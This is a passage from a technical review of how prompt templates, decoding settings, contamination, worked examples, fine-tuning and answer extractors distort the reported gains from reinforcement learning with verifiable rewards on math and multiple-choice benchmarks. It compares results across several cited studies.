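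*Reasoning or Memorization* concludes that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely reflect adaptation to the template, and that its scores converge to the 72.2% the untrained model reaches with greedy decoding and no template. A researcher who knew only the untrained model's 50.6% score with the template would see a gain of more than 20 points, although training had only raised the model to the score it already had without the template.

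Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, complicates this reading, because a question without a template may work well only because it matches text the model has memorised. There is good evidence that this happens. Given the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer 41.2% of the time without a template and 10.0% with one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and evaluation problems in the MATH collection are similar. The 72.2% may therefore overstate what the untrained model could do on new problems.

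Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the template also lowered the model's scores on tests that it seems not to have memorised. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could complete almost none of the problems in Minerva Math, LiveMathBench (a recent collection of 100 problems) and AIME 2025. With the template, its sampled accuracy fell from 11.4% to 8.9% on Minerva Math, from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench and from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025. These are relative losses of about 20% to 50%, compared with 29% on MATH-500.

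Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. This fits the memorisation account, because the competition took place after the model's release. But a template effect would also be almost invisible on that test. By the same figures, recovering all the accuracy lost to the template would add only about 3 points, or roughly one problem in 30.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up note to *Spurious Rewards* by the same team, reports that using placeholder text from LaTeX, a typesetting program, as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4%. The model did better with this text than with Qwen's default prompt or two prompts from other research groups. If the figure means percentage points and the starting score was the team's usual 49.4%, the result is about 69%, close to the scores without a template. Placeholder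 text gives no instructions on how to solve a problem or where to write the answer, so the default prompt was probably lowering the model's score.

### Template, temperature and token limit

Test settings can also lower a starting score and change the measured gain from RLVR without changing the answer format the model is asked for. Two such settings are the token limit and the temperature, which controls how often the model samples less probable tokens (a temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding).

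In *Reasoning or Memorization*, the template affected Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on this test far more than the decoding method did. The paper's four configurations all had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the two effects can be separated. Removing the template added 21.6 points under greedy decoding and 19.7 under sampling. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding added 3.7 points without the template and 1.8 with it. Part of these smaller gains may come from the software, which differed between the greedy and sampled runs.

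Temperature can have a larger effect on other models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that had already learned to write long solutions, most of them built from versions of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. An unsuitable temperature can inflate the apparent gain from training if it hurts the starting model more than the trained one. This is plausible because RLVR often concentrates probability on fewer responses, which should make the trained model less sensitive to random sampling. A better temperature would then raise the starting model's score without any change to its answer format.

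A low token limit cuts off some solutions before they reach an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reducing the limit lowered accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. If RLVR teaches a model to write shorter solutions, some of its gain may come from finishing within the limit, and a higher limit would give the starting model the same benefit without training. A higher limit wouldn't help when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeats itself endlessly, a problem the template may again be causing.

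The models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template and worst with no template, and the drop was largest for instruction-tuned models. Removing the template therefore does not reliably fix a low starting score. A fair starting score requires testing each model to find the prompt that suits it.

### An audit of seven papers

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an audit of seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, three papers that used a model's own confidence as the reward, and the paper that trained on a single example. They compared the starting scores in each paper with scores from Qwen's official releases or from the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues, then tried to guess the cause of any difference. They did not rerun any of the models.

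They concluded that most of the papers had understated their models' starting scores, so the size of the improvement was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in other people's tests. They argued that such a gain could be matched without any training by using a suitable prompt, temperature and token limit, extracting answers more reliably, or adding worked examples.

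The best-known dispute concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table compares three baselines with Shao and colleagues' final scores, calculated by adding their reported gains to their starting score. The highest baseline, from *Reasoning or Memorization*, was measured with greedy decoding and no template.

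| Reward in training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Particular wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format only | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

After training, the format-only model scores 1.1 points below the starting model's 64.3% baseline, a difference well within sampling error on 500 problems. If it gained 16.4 points, as the earlier abstract reports, it would score 65.8%, slightly above that baseline. Against the 72.2% baseline, the random and wrong-answer rewards appear to have added almost nothing, and only the correctness reward still shows a noticeable gain.

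The 49.4% is close to the 50.6% that both Liu and colleagues and *Reasoning or Memorization* found with a Qwen template, and to the 50.8% that Xin and colleagues started from, so it is not an arithmetic mistake. The groups evidently measured the same model under similar, unfavourable conditions. The 64.3% of Hochlehnert and colleagues and the 50.6% in *Reasoning or Memorization* both come from tests with a 4,096-token limit, and changing the sampling method changed this model's score by less than 4 points. Most of the gap between about 50% and 64% therefore probably comes from the prompt, though the groups' answer extractors may also have differed.

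More of the gain from training on one example remains under the same comparison. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scores 61.8% on MATH-500 without a template. Measured from that score, the model's gain from the correctness reward falls from 38 points to about 12, and its gain from format-only training falls from 29 points to about 3.

### Would a better test raise both scores?

These comparisons share a weakness in that the starting and trained scores come from different test set-ups. In an online discussion of the audit, a reader objected that a better set-up might add 15 points to every score. The starting model would then score 64%, the trained model might score well over 80%, and the gain would be as large as before. Supporting the audit's conclusion would require testing both models in the better set-up.

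The auditors agreed that this would be the right test but said that, as far as they knew, the weights of the papers' trained models were not public. They asked researchers to publish weights and individual responses in future. They said their main point was that if test settings alone can raise accuracy, a higher score after reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean better reasoning. The reader suggested that the audit showed that the papers' evidence was insufficient, not that their claims were false, and the auditors agreed.

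The same reader had found the 49% believable because Qwen's paper reports 55.4% for the base model with four worked examples. The auditors correctly replied that Qwen's figure is for the full MATH test set, not MATH-500, but that leaves much of the difference unexplained. MATH-500 is a random sample of the full set, so under the same conditions the two scores should usually be within about 4 points of each other. The reported scores, 55.4% and 64.3%, are almost 9 points apart, so the remaining difference must come largely from the prompt or some other part of the set-up.

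The template experiments give a reason to doubt that a better set-up would raise the scores before and after training equally. A model trained with a template has already learned to work with it, so removing the template should help it less than it helps the starting model. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different templates, the final scores were nearly the same even though the starting scores were 25 points apart. Shao and colleagues say in their follow-up note that their results hold across several prompts. If a gain persists under a prompt with which the starting model already does well, something other than the template must explain it.

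### Released models under matched settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared starting and trained models with public weights, running them in the same software and on the same type of hardware. They chose the best sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs for the AIME tests and three for MATH-500. Among the Qwen base models, the mathematics versions had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the others had a limit of 32,768. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning.

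| Starting model | Trained version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 51.7 → 73.5 | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.3 → 76.9 | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 64.3 → 76.5 | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.6 → 77.9 | 3.3 → 14.0 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
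| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

Every trained version still gained 12 to 22 points on MATH-500, so a low starting score can't account for the whole effect of RLVR on these models. But even with matched settings, the starting model may not have had its best prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's starting score of 51.7% varied by 5.5 points between runs and is about 10 points below the score Liu and colleagues obtained without a template. From that higher baseline, Oat-Zero's gain would be about 12 points instead of 22. For the 7B version, the gain over the corresponding baseline of 72.2% would be about 7 points instead of 15. These estimates are not final, because the trained models might also do better with another prompt.

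A new test set-up can raise the starting score and lower the trained one, as happened on AIME 2024 with Oat-Zero, the model Liu and colleagues trained. They reported 16.7% for the starting model with the Qwen-Math template and 43.3% for the trained 7B version, a gain of 26.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 20.7% and 28.0%, a gain of 7.3 points. The difference is probably due mainly to chance, not format, because the 43.3% came from a single greedy run on 30 problems, of which the model solved 13.

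Chance matters even more when the starting model has already learned to write complete solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 in these tests. Open-RS3, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 29.7%, although its developers had reported 46.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for most models trained from the distilled model. Only DeepScaleR, which rose to 37.0%, had clear gains across tests. Template mismatch is unlikely to have caused the earlier reported gains, since the starting model already answered in the expected form. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by several correct answers on the 30 AIME questions.

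Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made a similar comparison for seven trained models, averaging 32 responses per problem under a shared scorer and family of prompts. For Open-RS3 they measured 30.9%, close to the result of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Over 14 combinations of model and test, the published score was higher than theirs in eight, by up to 15.8 points, and lower in six, by up to 6.4 points. They attribute the differences to prompt templates, test versions, the number of responses and scoring rules, but they do not measure each cause separately. The 14 comparisons cover only trained models, so they can't establish the paper's further claim that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions. A gain also depends on how those conditions change the starting score.

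## Worked examples and brief fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning

Researchers can also raise a starting model's score by putting worked examples in the prompt or by briefly fine-tuning the model on sample solutions, training it to predict them token by token. If either of these low-compute methods matches RLVR's score, the starting model needed little new knowledge to reach it. It is harder to establish whether that method and RLVR changed the same thing.

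### One worked example in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* also tests the wind-and-sail problem, used there for training, as a worked example in the prompt. The researchers put the problem and a solution written by the model itself before each test question. For comparison, they used the four worked examples from Qwen's official test software, and the first of them alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages over the same six tests as before.

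| Method | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0 | 17.6 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
| First official example | 34.6 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| Four official examples | 49.8 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
| Sail problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| RLVR on the sail problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sail example produced 87% of RLVR's gain on MATH-500 and 84% of its average gain. For the 1.5B version, it produced about 63% and 45%, respectively.

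The remaining difference for the 7B model is small enough to doubt. RLVR led by 3.8 points on MATH-500, or 19 problems. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same tests, which favours RLVR. Numerical precision also matters for differences this small. Saving the untrained 1.5B model through the training software moved its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%. The prompted 7B model beat the trained one by 2.2 to 2.5 points on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, and was well behind only on two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. By contrast, RLVR led on all six tests for the 1.5B model, including by 13.8 points on MATH-500.

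### Does the example teach only the format?

The first official example lowered the average score of both models. On AMC 2023, it cut the 1.5B model's accuracy from 28.1% to 14.4%, although that model already boxed 83% of its answers there without an example. If any complete solution could show the model what an answer looks like, the official examples should have worked about as well as the sail problem.

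One likely reason is that the model wrote the sail solution itself, so the example encourages a style it already uses, while the official solutions may encourage one it handles less well. The sail prompt also repeats the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The researchers could have separated these influences by pairing an official problem with a solution written by the model, but they did not. The sail example probably did not help by teaching new mathematics, since the untrained 1.5B model already completes every step except the final cube root with high probability.

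The boxing rates allow a closer check for the 1.5B model. Before training, it boxed between 59% and 83% of its answers, depending on the test. Dividing its score on each test by its boxing rate, as with the MATH-500 score earlier, gives the score to expect if it boxed every answer and remained as accurate as it was on the answers it did box.

| Test | No example | Expected with every answer boxed | Sail example in the prompt | RLVR on the sail problem |
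|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 72.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 29.2 | 25.6 | 33.5 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Average | 17.6 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 35.0 |

The expected scores and the prompted scores differ by 0.3 points on average, and by more than 4 points only on Minerva Math. The sail example therefore raised scores about as much as finishing and boxing every response would, while RLVR added almost ten points more. The agreement may be partly luck, because the researchers don't report how often the prompted model boxed its answers. "Format" here also includes finishing the response. The judge in the same study found very few correct answers outside the box, so most of the gain must have come from responses that previously reached no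 answer.

For the 7B model, a simpler explanation may be that the sail example mostly undid the harm from the template. *Reasoning or Memorization* measured 72.2% on MATH-500 with no template and no example, only 3.2 points below the score with the sail example. How far examples can replace training also depends on the test. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues' examples recovered nearly all of the gain from training, but on MATH-500 they recovered about a third.

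### Fine-tuning on a small set of solutions

A clean test of fine-tuning would take a model's own solutions, change only the final marker, train the model on the edited solutions, and compare it with an RLVR-trained copy under both strict and lenient scorers. The published experiments include only parts of this test, so there is little direct evidence. Chang and colleagues isolated the marker most carefully, but their fine-tuning on worked solutions also made the model worse at the problems.

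Xin and colleagues compared three ways of teaching the format on problems from the MATH collection: GRPO with their format-only reward, ordinary fine-tuning on correct worked solutions, and online fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples responses from the current model and trains it on those with a correct format. GRPO and online fine-tuning both taught the format more efficiently than ordinary fine-tuning did. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the sampling, which keeps the training text matched to what the model currently writes. The sail example in the prompt may have worked for a similar reason, since the model had also written it.

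Online fine-tuning is hardly an alternative to reinforcement learning, though. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y to a question, r the format-only reward and q, as before, the probability of a readable answer. Then

∇q = E[r ∇ ln π(y)] = q × E[∇ ln π(y) | r = 1].

The left-hand side is the direction in which a format-only reward moves the parameters, before GRPO rescales it. The expectation on the far right is the direction in which fine-tuning on readable samples moves them. The two differ only by the factor q, so online fine-tuning moves the parameters in the same direction as the format-only reward, with a relatively larger step when readable answers are rare. The success of online fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning on a fixed set of solutions can do.

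Fixed sets of examples have a mixed record. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on long mathematical solutions, and the model's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised this model, the original base model, the instruction-tuned version and a model fine-tuned on short solutions to nearly 60%, with responses of about 700 tokens. Fine-tuning on long solutions alone produced none of this gain. However, it was not intended to teach only the format, and a model that copies long solutions may run out of tokens before it answers.

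Accuracy after fine-tuning also depends heavily on the choice of solutions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for five epochs on 1,000 solutions from each of four public collections separately. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points between collections. The source should hardly matter if the solutions taught the model only where to put its answer. Brief fine-tuning evidently also changes how the model solves problems, for better or worse, so accuracy after fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of learning the format.

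Another approach is to teach the model the format first and then see what RLVR still changes. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned it on 1,560 solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by adding and subtracting given numbers, and separately on 128 solutions to long sums. They said this was only to make responses follow the required format. They then ran RLVR for 5,000 steps on Countdown and 2,600 on the sums.

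RLVR still shifted the models towards the methods that succeeded most often. To measure a method's success rate, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a response that used the method and let it finish. In Countdown these rates barely changed, so most of the improvement came from choosing better methods. Learning to use answer tags can't explain that shift, because the fine-tuning had already taught the models to use them. The comparison starts after the fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the fine-tuning added. The Countdown solutions used for fine-tuning were correct responses from a 7B model, and they showed the smaller model how to play as well as how to report an answer.

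Their theory, in which a model again chooses among methods with fixed success rates sᵢ, explains how fine-tuning and RLVR can reach different accuracies. Fine-tuning teaches the model to use the methods in the same proportions as the sample solutions, so if a fraction pᵢ of the solutions use method i, the accuracy is Σ pᵢsᵢ. RLVR with little or no penalty for drifting from the earlier model moves the model towards the method with the highest sᵢ. If half the solutions use a method that works 90% of the time and half use one that works 50% of the time, fine-tuning ends at 70% and RLVR at 90%. Fine-tuning matches RLVR only when nearly all the sample solutions use the best method.

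### Solutions with the numbers removed

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points before any instruction tuning. To teach only the form of solutions, they masked the numbers in both questions and solutions and kept the wording and the order of the steps. They tested the models on synthetic arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K.

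Fine-tuning on complete solutions became effective at earlier checkpoints than fine-tuning on masked ones. The masked solutions helped most after the developers switched to a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. Reinforcement learning followed a similar order, and correct rewards became effective before random ones. One would expect this order if form helps only a model that can already do the arithmetic. But a masked solution still shows which operations to write and in what order, so a model can learn more from it than from an answer marker.

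Mao and colleagues rightly call the comparison qualitative. They extracted 22 values from the lines of an earlier figure and have no results for individual training runs. The fine-tuning values are the best scores reached, while the reinforcement learning values are the scores at the end of each run. They also have not established that the training budgets or test details match. We therefore can't determine from these data what share of an RLVR gain the masked solutions recover.

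The form of a solution also includes where it stops. A checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B from the end of pretraining scored 15.5% when the extractor read its whole output, because the model sometimes answered the question and then wrote another one. When Mao and colleagues cut each output at the first sign of a new question or a blank line, the score rose to 53%. Almost any training that taught this model to stop could produce a large apparent gain.

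In a related experiment, they trained OLMo-2 with random rewards and replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the mathematics instruction, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points, and the best rose from about 20% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run gained that much. The form of the task alone can apparently produce a large improvement in this model, but not reliably, since the average run with the instruction ended slightly below its starting score. Such improvements also don't require the model to adopt the requested format. In a wider set of random-reward experiments, 15 runs reached at least 50% under lenient scoring, but 11 of them scored zero under a scorer that required the answer line specified in the prompt.

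### Adapting every model before the test

Wang and Heckel proposed giving every model the same short adaptation before comparing them, to remove differences in familiarity with the test. The adaptation has two stages, both using GRPO. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, it writes 32 responses to each question, and the most common answer is treated as correct.

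Wang and Heckel applied this adaptation to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or both. In the published scores, the trained versions led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After adaptation, the lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained versions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on MATH-500. Its published scores were 0.6% before RLVR and 50.0% after it. With adaptation, the model scored 40.5% without RLVR and 46.3% with it. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

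The first problem with this conclusion is that the scores before adaptation come from the original papers and the scores after it come from Wang and Heckel's tests, so differences in test settings may explain part of the change. The Llama model trained with RLVR lost 3.7 points between the two measurements, which accounts for some of the narrowing.

A deeper problem is that the adaptation is itself reinforcement learning, and its first stage closely resembles the one-problem training that doubled the 1.5B model's MATH-500 score. Suppose RLVR adds ten points of real skill to a model that has never been trained with it, and nothing to a model that has. Adapting every model would then close the gap between them, as Wang and Heckel observed, even though the original gain was real skill.

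The second stage can raise accuracy with no change in format. If 13 of 32 boxed responses give the right answer and the other 19 are spread over many wrong ones, the vote picks the right answer, and training can push the model's accuracy on that question from 41% towards 100%. When a wrong answer is the most common, training pushes accuracy down. The model becomes more consistent, which is a real improvement for anyone who asks it a question only once. On MATH-500, this stage alone raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the first stage alone did.

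Wang and Heckel checked whether the models were overfitting to particular questions by adapting them on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same. This answers the concern about overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a gain in real skill, which would also carry over to new questions.

Other results favour their reading. The adaptation uses one known answer, and voting among a model's own responses adds no outside knowledge, so the base model must already have been able to produce most of the answers it later got right. On a test of clinical diagnosis, four labelled cases were enough for the first stage, and adaptation raised MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. The model can hardly have learned much medicine from four cases. Adaptation also doesn't make all models equal, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a much stronger model's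 solutions, kept its lead. The experiment is good evidence that a short run of reinforcement learning can replace much of a long one, but it doesn't show whether the gains come from familiarity with the format or from more reliable reasoning.

### The trained model under the base prompt

Most prompt experiments give the starting model a better prompt. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the trained model's usual prompt with the one they used for the base model.

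Li and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong in its default response but answered correctly at least once in repeated attempts. On GSM8K, the trained model solved 58 of 125 such questions with its own prompt format and 24 with the base model's. On DART-Math, another set of mathematics problems, it solved 24 of 85 with its own format and 12 with the base model's. With the base model's format, it therefore solved 41% as many of these questions on GSM8K and 50% as many on DART-Math. Li and colleagues conclude that formatting explains only part of the gain.

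Both halves of that split are uncertain. A trained model may do worse under an unfamiliar prompt for reasons unrelated to the answer format, as base models do under a chat template, so the questions it lost may not all be format gain. The questions it kept may not all be the result of training. The base model had missed them on one attempt and solved them on another, and if the default response was sampled at random, a second try by the base model would have solved some of them. Li and colleagues found that training most often fixed questions the base model already answered correctly in more than 35% of attempts, which are the ones it is most likely to solve by chance on a second try. Giving the base model a second try as a control would show how much this matters.

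### Equal scores from different changes

Even when a worked example or brief fine-tuning reaches the same score as RLVR, it may not have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 377 of the 500 MATH-500 problems with the sail example in its prompt, and 396 after RLVR. At least 273 problems must have been solved both times, but the trained model could have missed up to 104 that the prompted model solved. Determining whether the two methods helped with the same questions requires comparing the results problem by problem.

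Two methods can both raise single-attempt accuracy yet have opposite effects on the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Li and colleagues tested several models from one OLMo line on 150 DART-Math problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. RLVR on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 12.7% to 25.3%, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 74.0% to 60.7%. Fine-tuning on reasoning solutions raised both figures, to 62.0% and 82.0%. That fine-tuning was far from brief or limited to format, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

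Differences of this kind can affect later training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that a high score after fine-tuning does not reliably predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning afterwards, and that such scores can favour simpler examples. Steering experiments by Du and colleagues, which intervened inside the model, matched short RLVR in use of the marker but recovered little of the longer-trained model's skill in calculation.

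Combining the methods is a more direct test. If a worked example and RLVR provided exactly the same thing, RLVR should add nothing when the example is already in the prompt. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a worked example in the prompt, most of its format gain disappeared, but most of its small lenient gain remained.

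## How the choice of answer extractor changes the reported gain

A model's score can change even when its responses stay the same, because different extractors can find different answers in the same text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer all 1,319 GSM8K test problems once and graded the same responses with three extraction rules.

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
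|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The `####` rule missed the answer in some responses that continued after the marker or put the final value elsewhere. The rule with the most patterns did worst, because its patterns also matched intermediate steps. On the cookie problem, such a rule could stop at "4 × 24 = 96" and return 96 instead of 6.

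Verma graded only one model, so the spread of almost 36 points is in a score, not in a gain.

### When a reading error becomes a gain

With H again as the share of correct committed answers, let m be the share of those that the extractor misses. If the extractor never credits a wrong answer, the measured accuracy is H(1 − m), and the measured gain is

H₁(1 − m₁) − H₀(1 − m₀) = (1 − m₁)(H₁ − H₀) + H₀(m₀ − m₁).

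The term with H₁ − H₀ is the real gain, reduced by the share of answers the extractor still misses after training. The term with m₀ − m₁ is a false gain, which is zero when the extractor misses the same share of both models' answers. If it misses 30% of both models' answers and training raises H from 60% to 80%, the scores are 42% and 56%, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 14. If H stays at 80% while m falls from 50% to 10%, the scores are 40% and 72%, and the entire 32-point gain is false.

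An extractor that misses many of the starting model's correct answers can create a very large false gain. *Learning to Look* (2026) tested a pretrained model on MMMU, a set of questions about images. The model scored 0.089 with the test software's default extractor, largely because the extractor could not parse responses that reasoned before answering. The same saved responses scored 0.551 with a fixed sequence of better rules. Under the default extractor, training that only taught the model to end each response with a bare letter could have appeared to add 46 points. *Learning to Look* avoided this by applying the same rules to every model.

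Unequal losses can also hide an improvement. In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B learned from a stronger model's solutions and picked up their wordy style. The share of responses cut off at the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and no extractor could have recovered the missing answers. This training looked like the most destructive of the methods tested when judged by the number of problems the model could no longer solve, but it was the most effective on AIME, where it added 13 to 16 points.

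### Released models and copied extractors

Lyu measured the false gain on pairs of models that other groups had released. Each pair is a base model and a version trained from it with RLVR, with no fine-tuning in between. Four of the seven pairs in the main study showed a clear gain that could be split. Two of these have Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, with SimpleRL-Zoo and SimpleRL-Zero as the trained versions. The other two are Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each with its SimpleRL-Zoo version.

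The main tests were multiple-choice: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; MMLU-Pro, its harder successor; and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions. These models were trained with RLVR on mathematics, so researchers would normally take a gain on such tests as a sign that the training carried over to other subjects.

Lyu generated up to 500 responses per model on each test under two prompts: one with an instruction to put the answer letter in a box, and one with no format instruction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its trained versions, however, the chat template's default message also includes an instruction to box the answer.

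Lyu then graded the saved responses with extractors copied from public code, four of which can read multiple-choice answers. For comparison, Lyu wrote a fixed extractor that applies the same rules to both models. It looks for a letter in a box, then after "the answer is" or "Answer:", then alone on a line, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it returns no answer.

Write g for the gain that a copied extractor reports and f for the gain that the fixed extractor finds in the same responses. The format gain is again the difference, g − f, and the format share is

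(g − f) / g.

The question about the runner's speed comes from ARC-Challenge. On all 500 questions from that test, with the prompt that asks for a box, the extractors gave these gains for Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then a stated answer | +9.8 |
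| Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code | Box, then a letter in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

By the definition, 20.8 of the 30.6 points, or 68%, are format gain. This share is probably too low. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses and in 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56 base model responses, usually in an option written out in full on its own line. If the gain of 1.0 points measured with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor is right, format accounts for about 97% of the 30.6 points.

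### Four fifths of the multiple-choice gain

Lyu pooled 46 comparisons, each with one pair of models, one test, one prompt and one copied extractor. The pool included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain in which the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's responses and the two models' rates differed by no more than 20 points. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Summed over all 46 comparisons, the format share is 82%. Its 95% interval of 77 to 87% accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

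The gain comes from a change in where the models write their answers. Among multiple-choice responses whose answers the fixed extractor could read, 27% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58% from the trained models. Nearly all the other base-model answers were in sentences. The token limit doesn't explain the difference, because the rates were 35% and 82% on questions where neither model reached it.

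Prompting for a boxed answer narrows the gap but does not close it. The share is 79% with that prompt and 86% with the plain prompt.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so errors in it could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses and recorded which option each chose, and a third settled their disagreements. The models received the question and options, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response. When the fixed extractor found a letter, they found the same one 98.6% of the time.

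The three language models that read the responses also found answers in many where the fixed extractor had found none, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models (52%) than for the base models (39%). Using their answers lowers the format share from 82% to 77%, but under the rule that Lyu set in advance, the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. No person read the responses, unlike in the study by Chang and colleagues, so errors common to all three language models would go unnoticed.

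Lyu's check using the Qwen2.5-Math extractor as the reference, instead of the fixed one, gives weaker support. The share was 78% over the comparisons that extractor could read. But on five of the 18 comparisons that both references could read, one showed that training had helped and the other showed that it had hurt. Their pooled results are similar partly because large differences between them cancel out.

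Disagreement of this size is common among the copied extractors. Across 112 combinations of pair, test and prompt, including mathematics tests, the largest and smallest gains reported for the same responses differ by a median of 15 points. The median falls to about 10 points without the two simple-evals extractors, which look for an "Answer:" line that neither prompt specified. On 14 of 25 readable comparisons, the simple-evals multiple-choice extractor gave the trained model a score of exactly 0% because that model put its answers in boxes.

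When the Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor finds no boxed answer, it returns the whole response, and Lyu's scoring compares only the first character with the answer key. A response that begins with the word "Answer" therefore counts as option A. This credited about 7% of the base models' multiple-choice responses and 5% of the trained models'.

### How the share changes with extractor, prompt and model

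The 82% share mostly reflects box-only extractors and Qwen models, and other conditions give quite different shares. The two extractors that read only boxes account for 89% of the pooled gain, and the three Qwen pairs for more than 98%.

| Condition | Format share |
|---|---|
| Main result, four 7B pairs | 82% |
| Main result, every comparison with a non-zero gain | 75% |
| Extractors that read only the box | 83 to 85% |
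| Extractor that also reads letters in the text | 56% |
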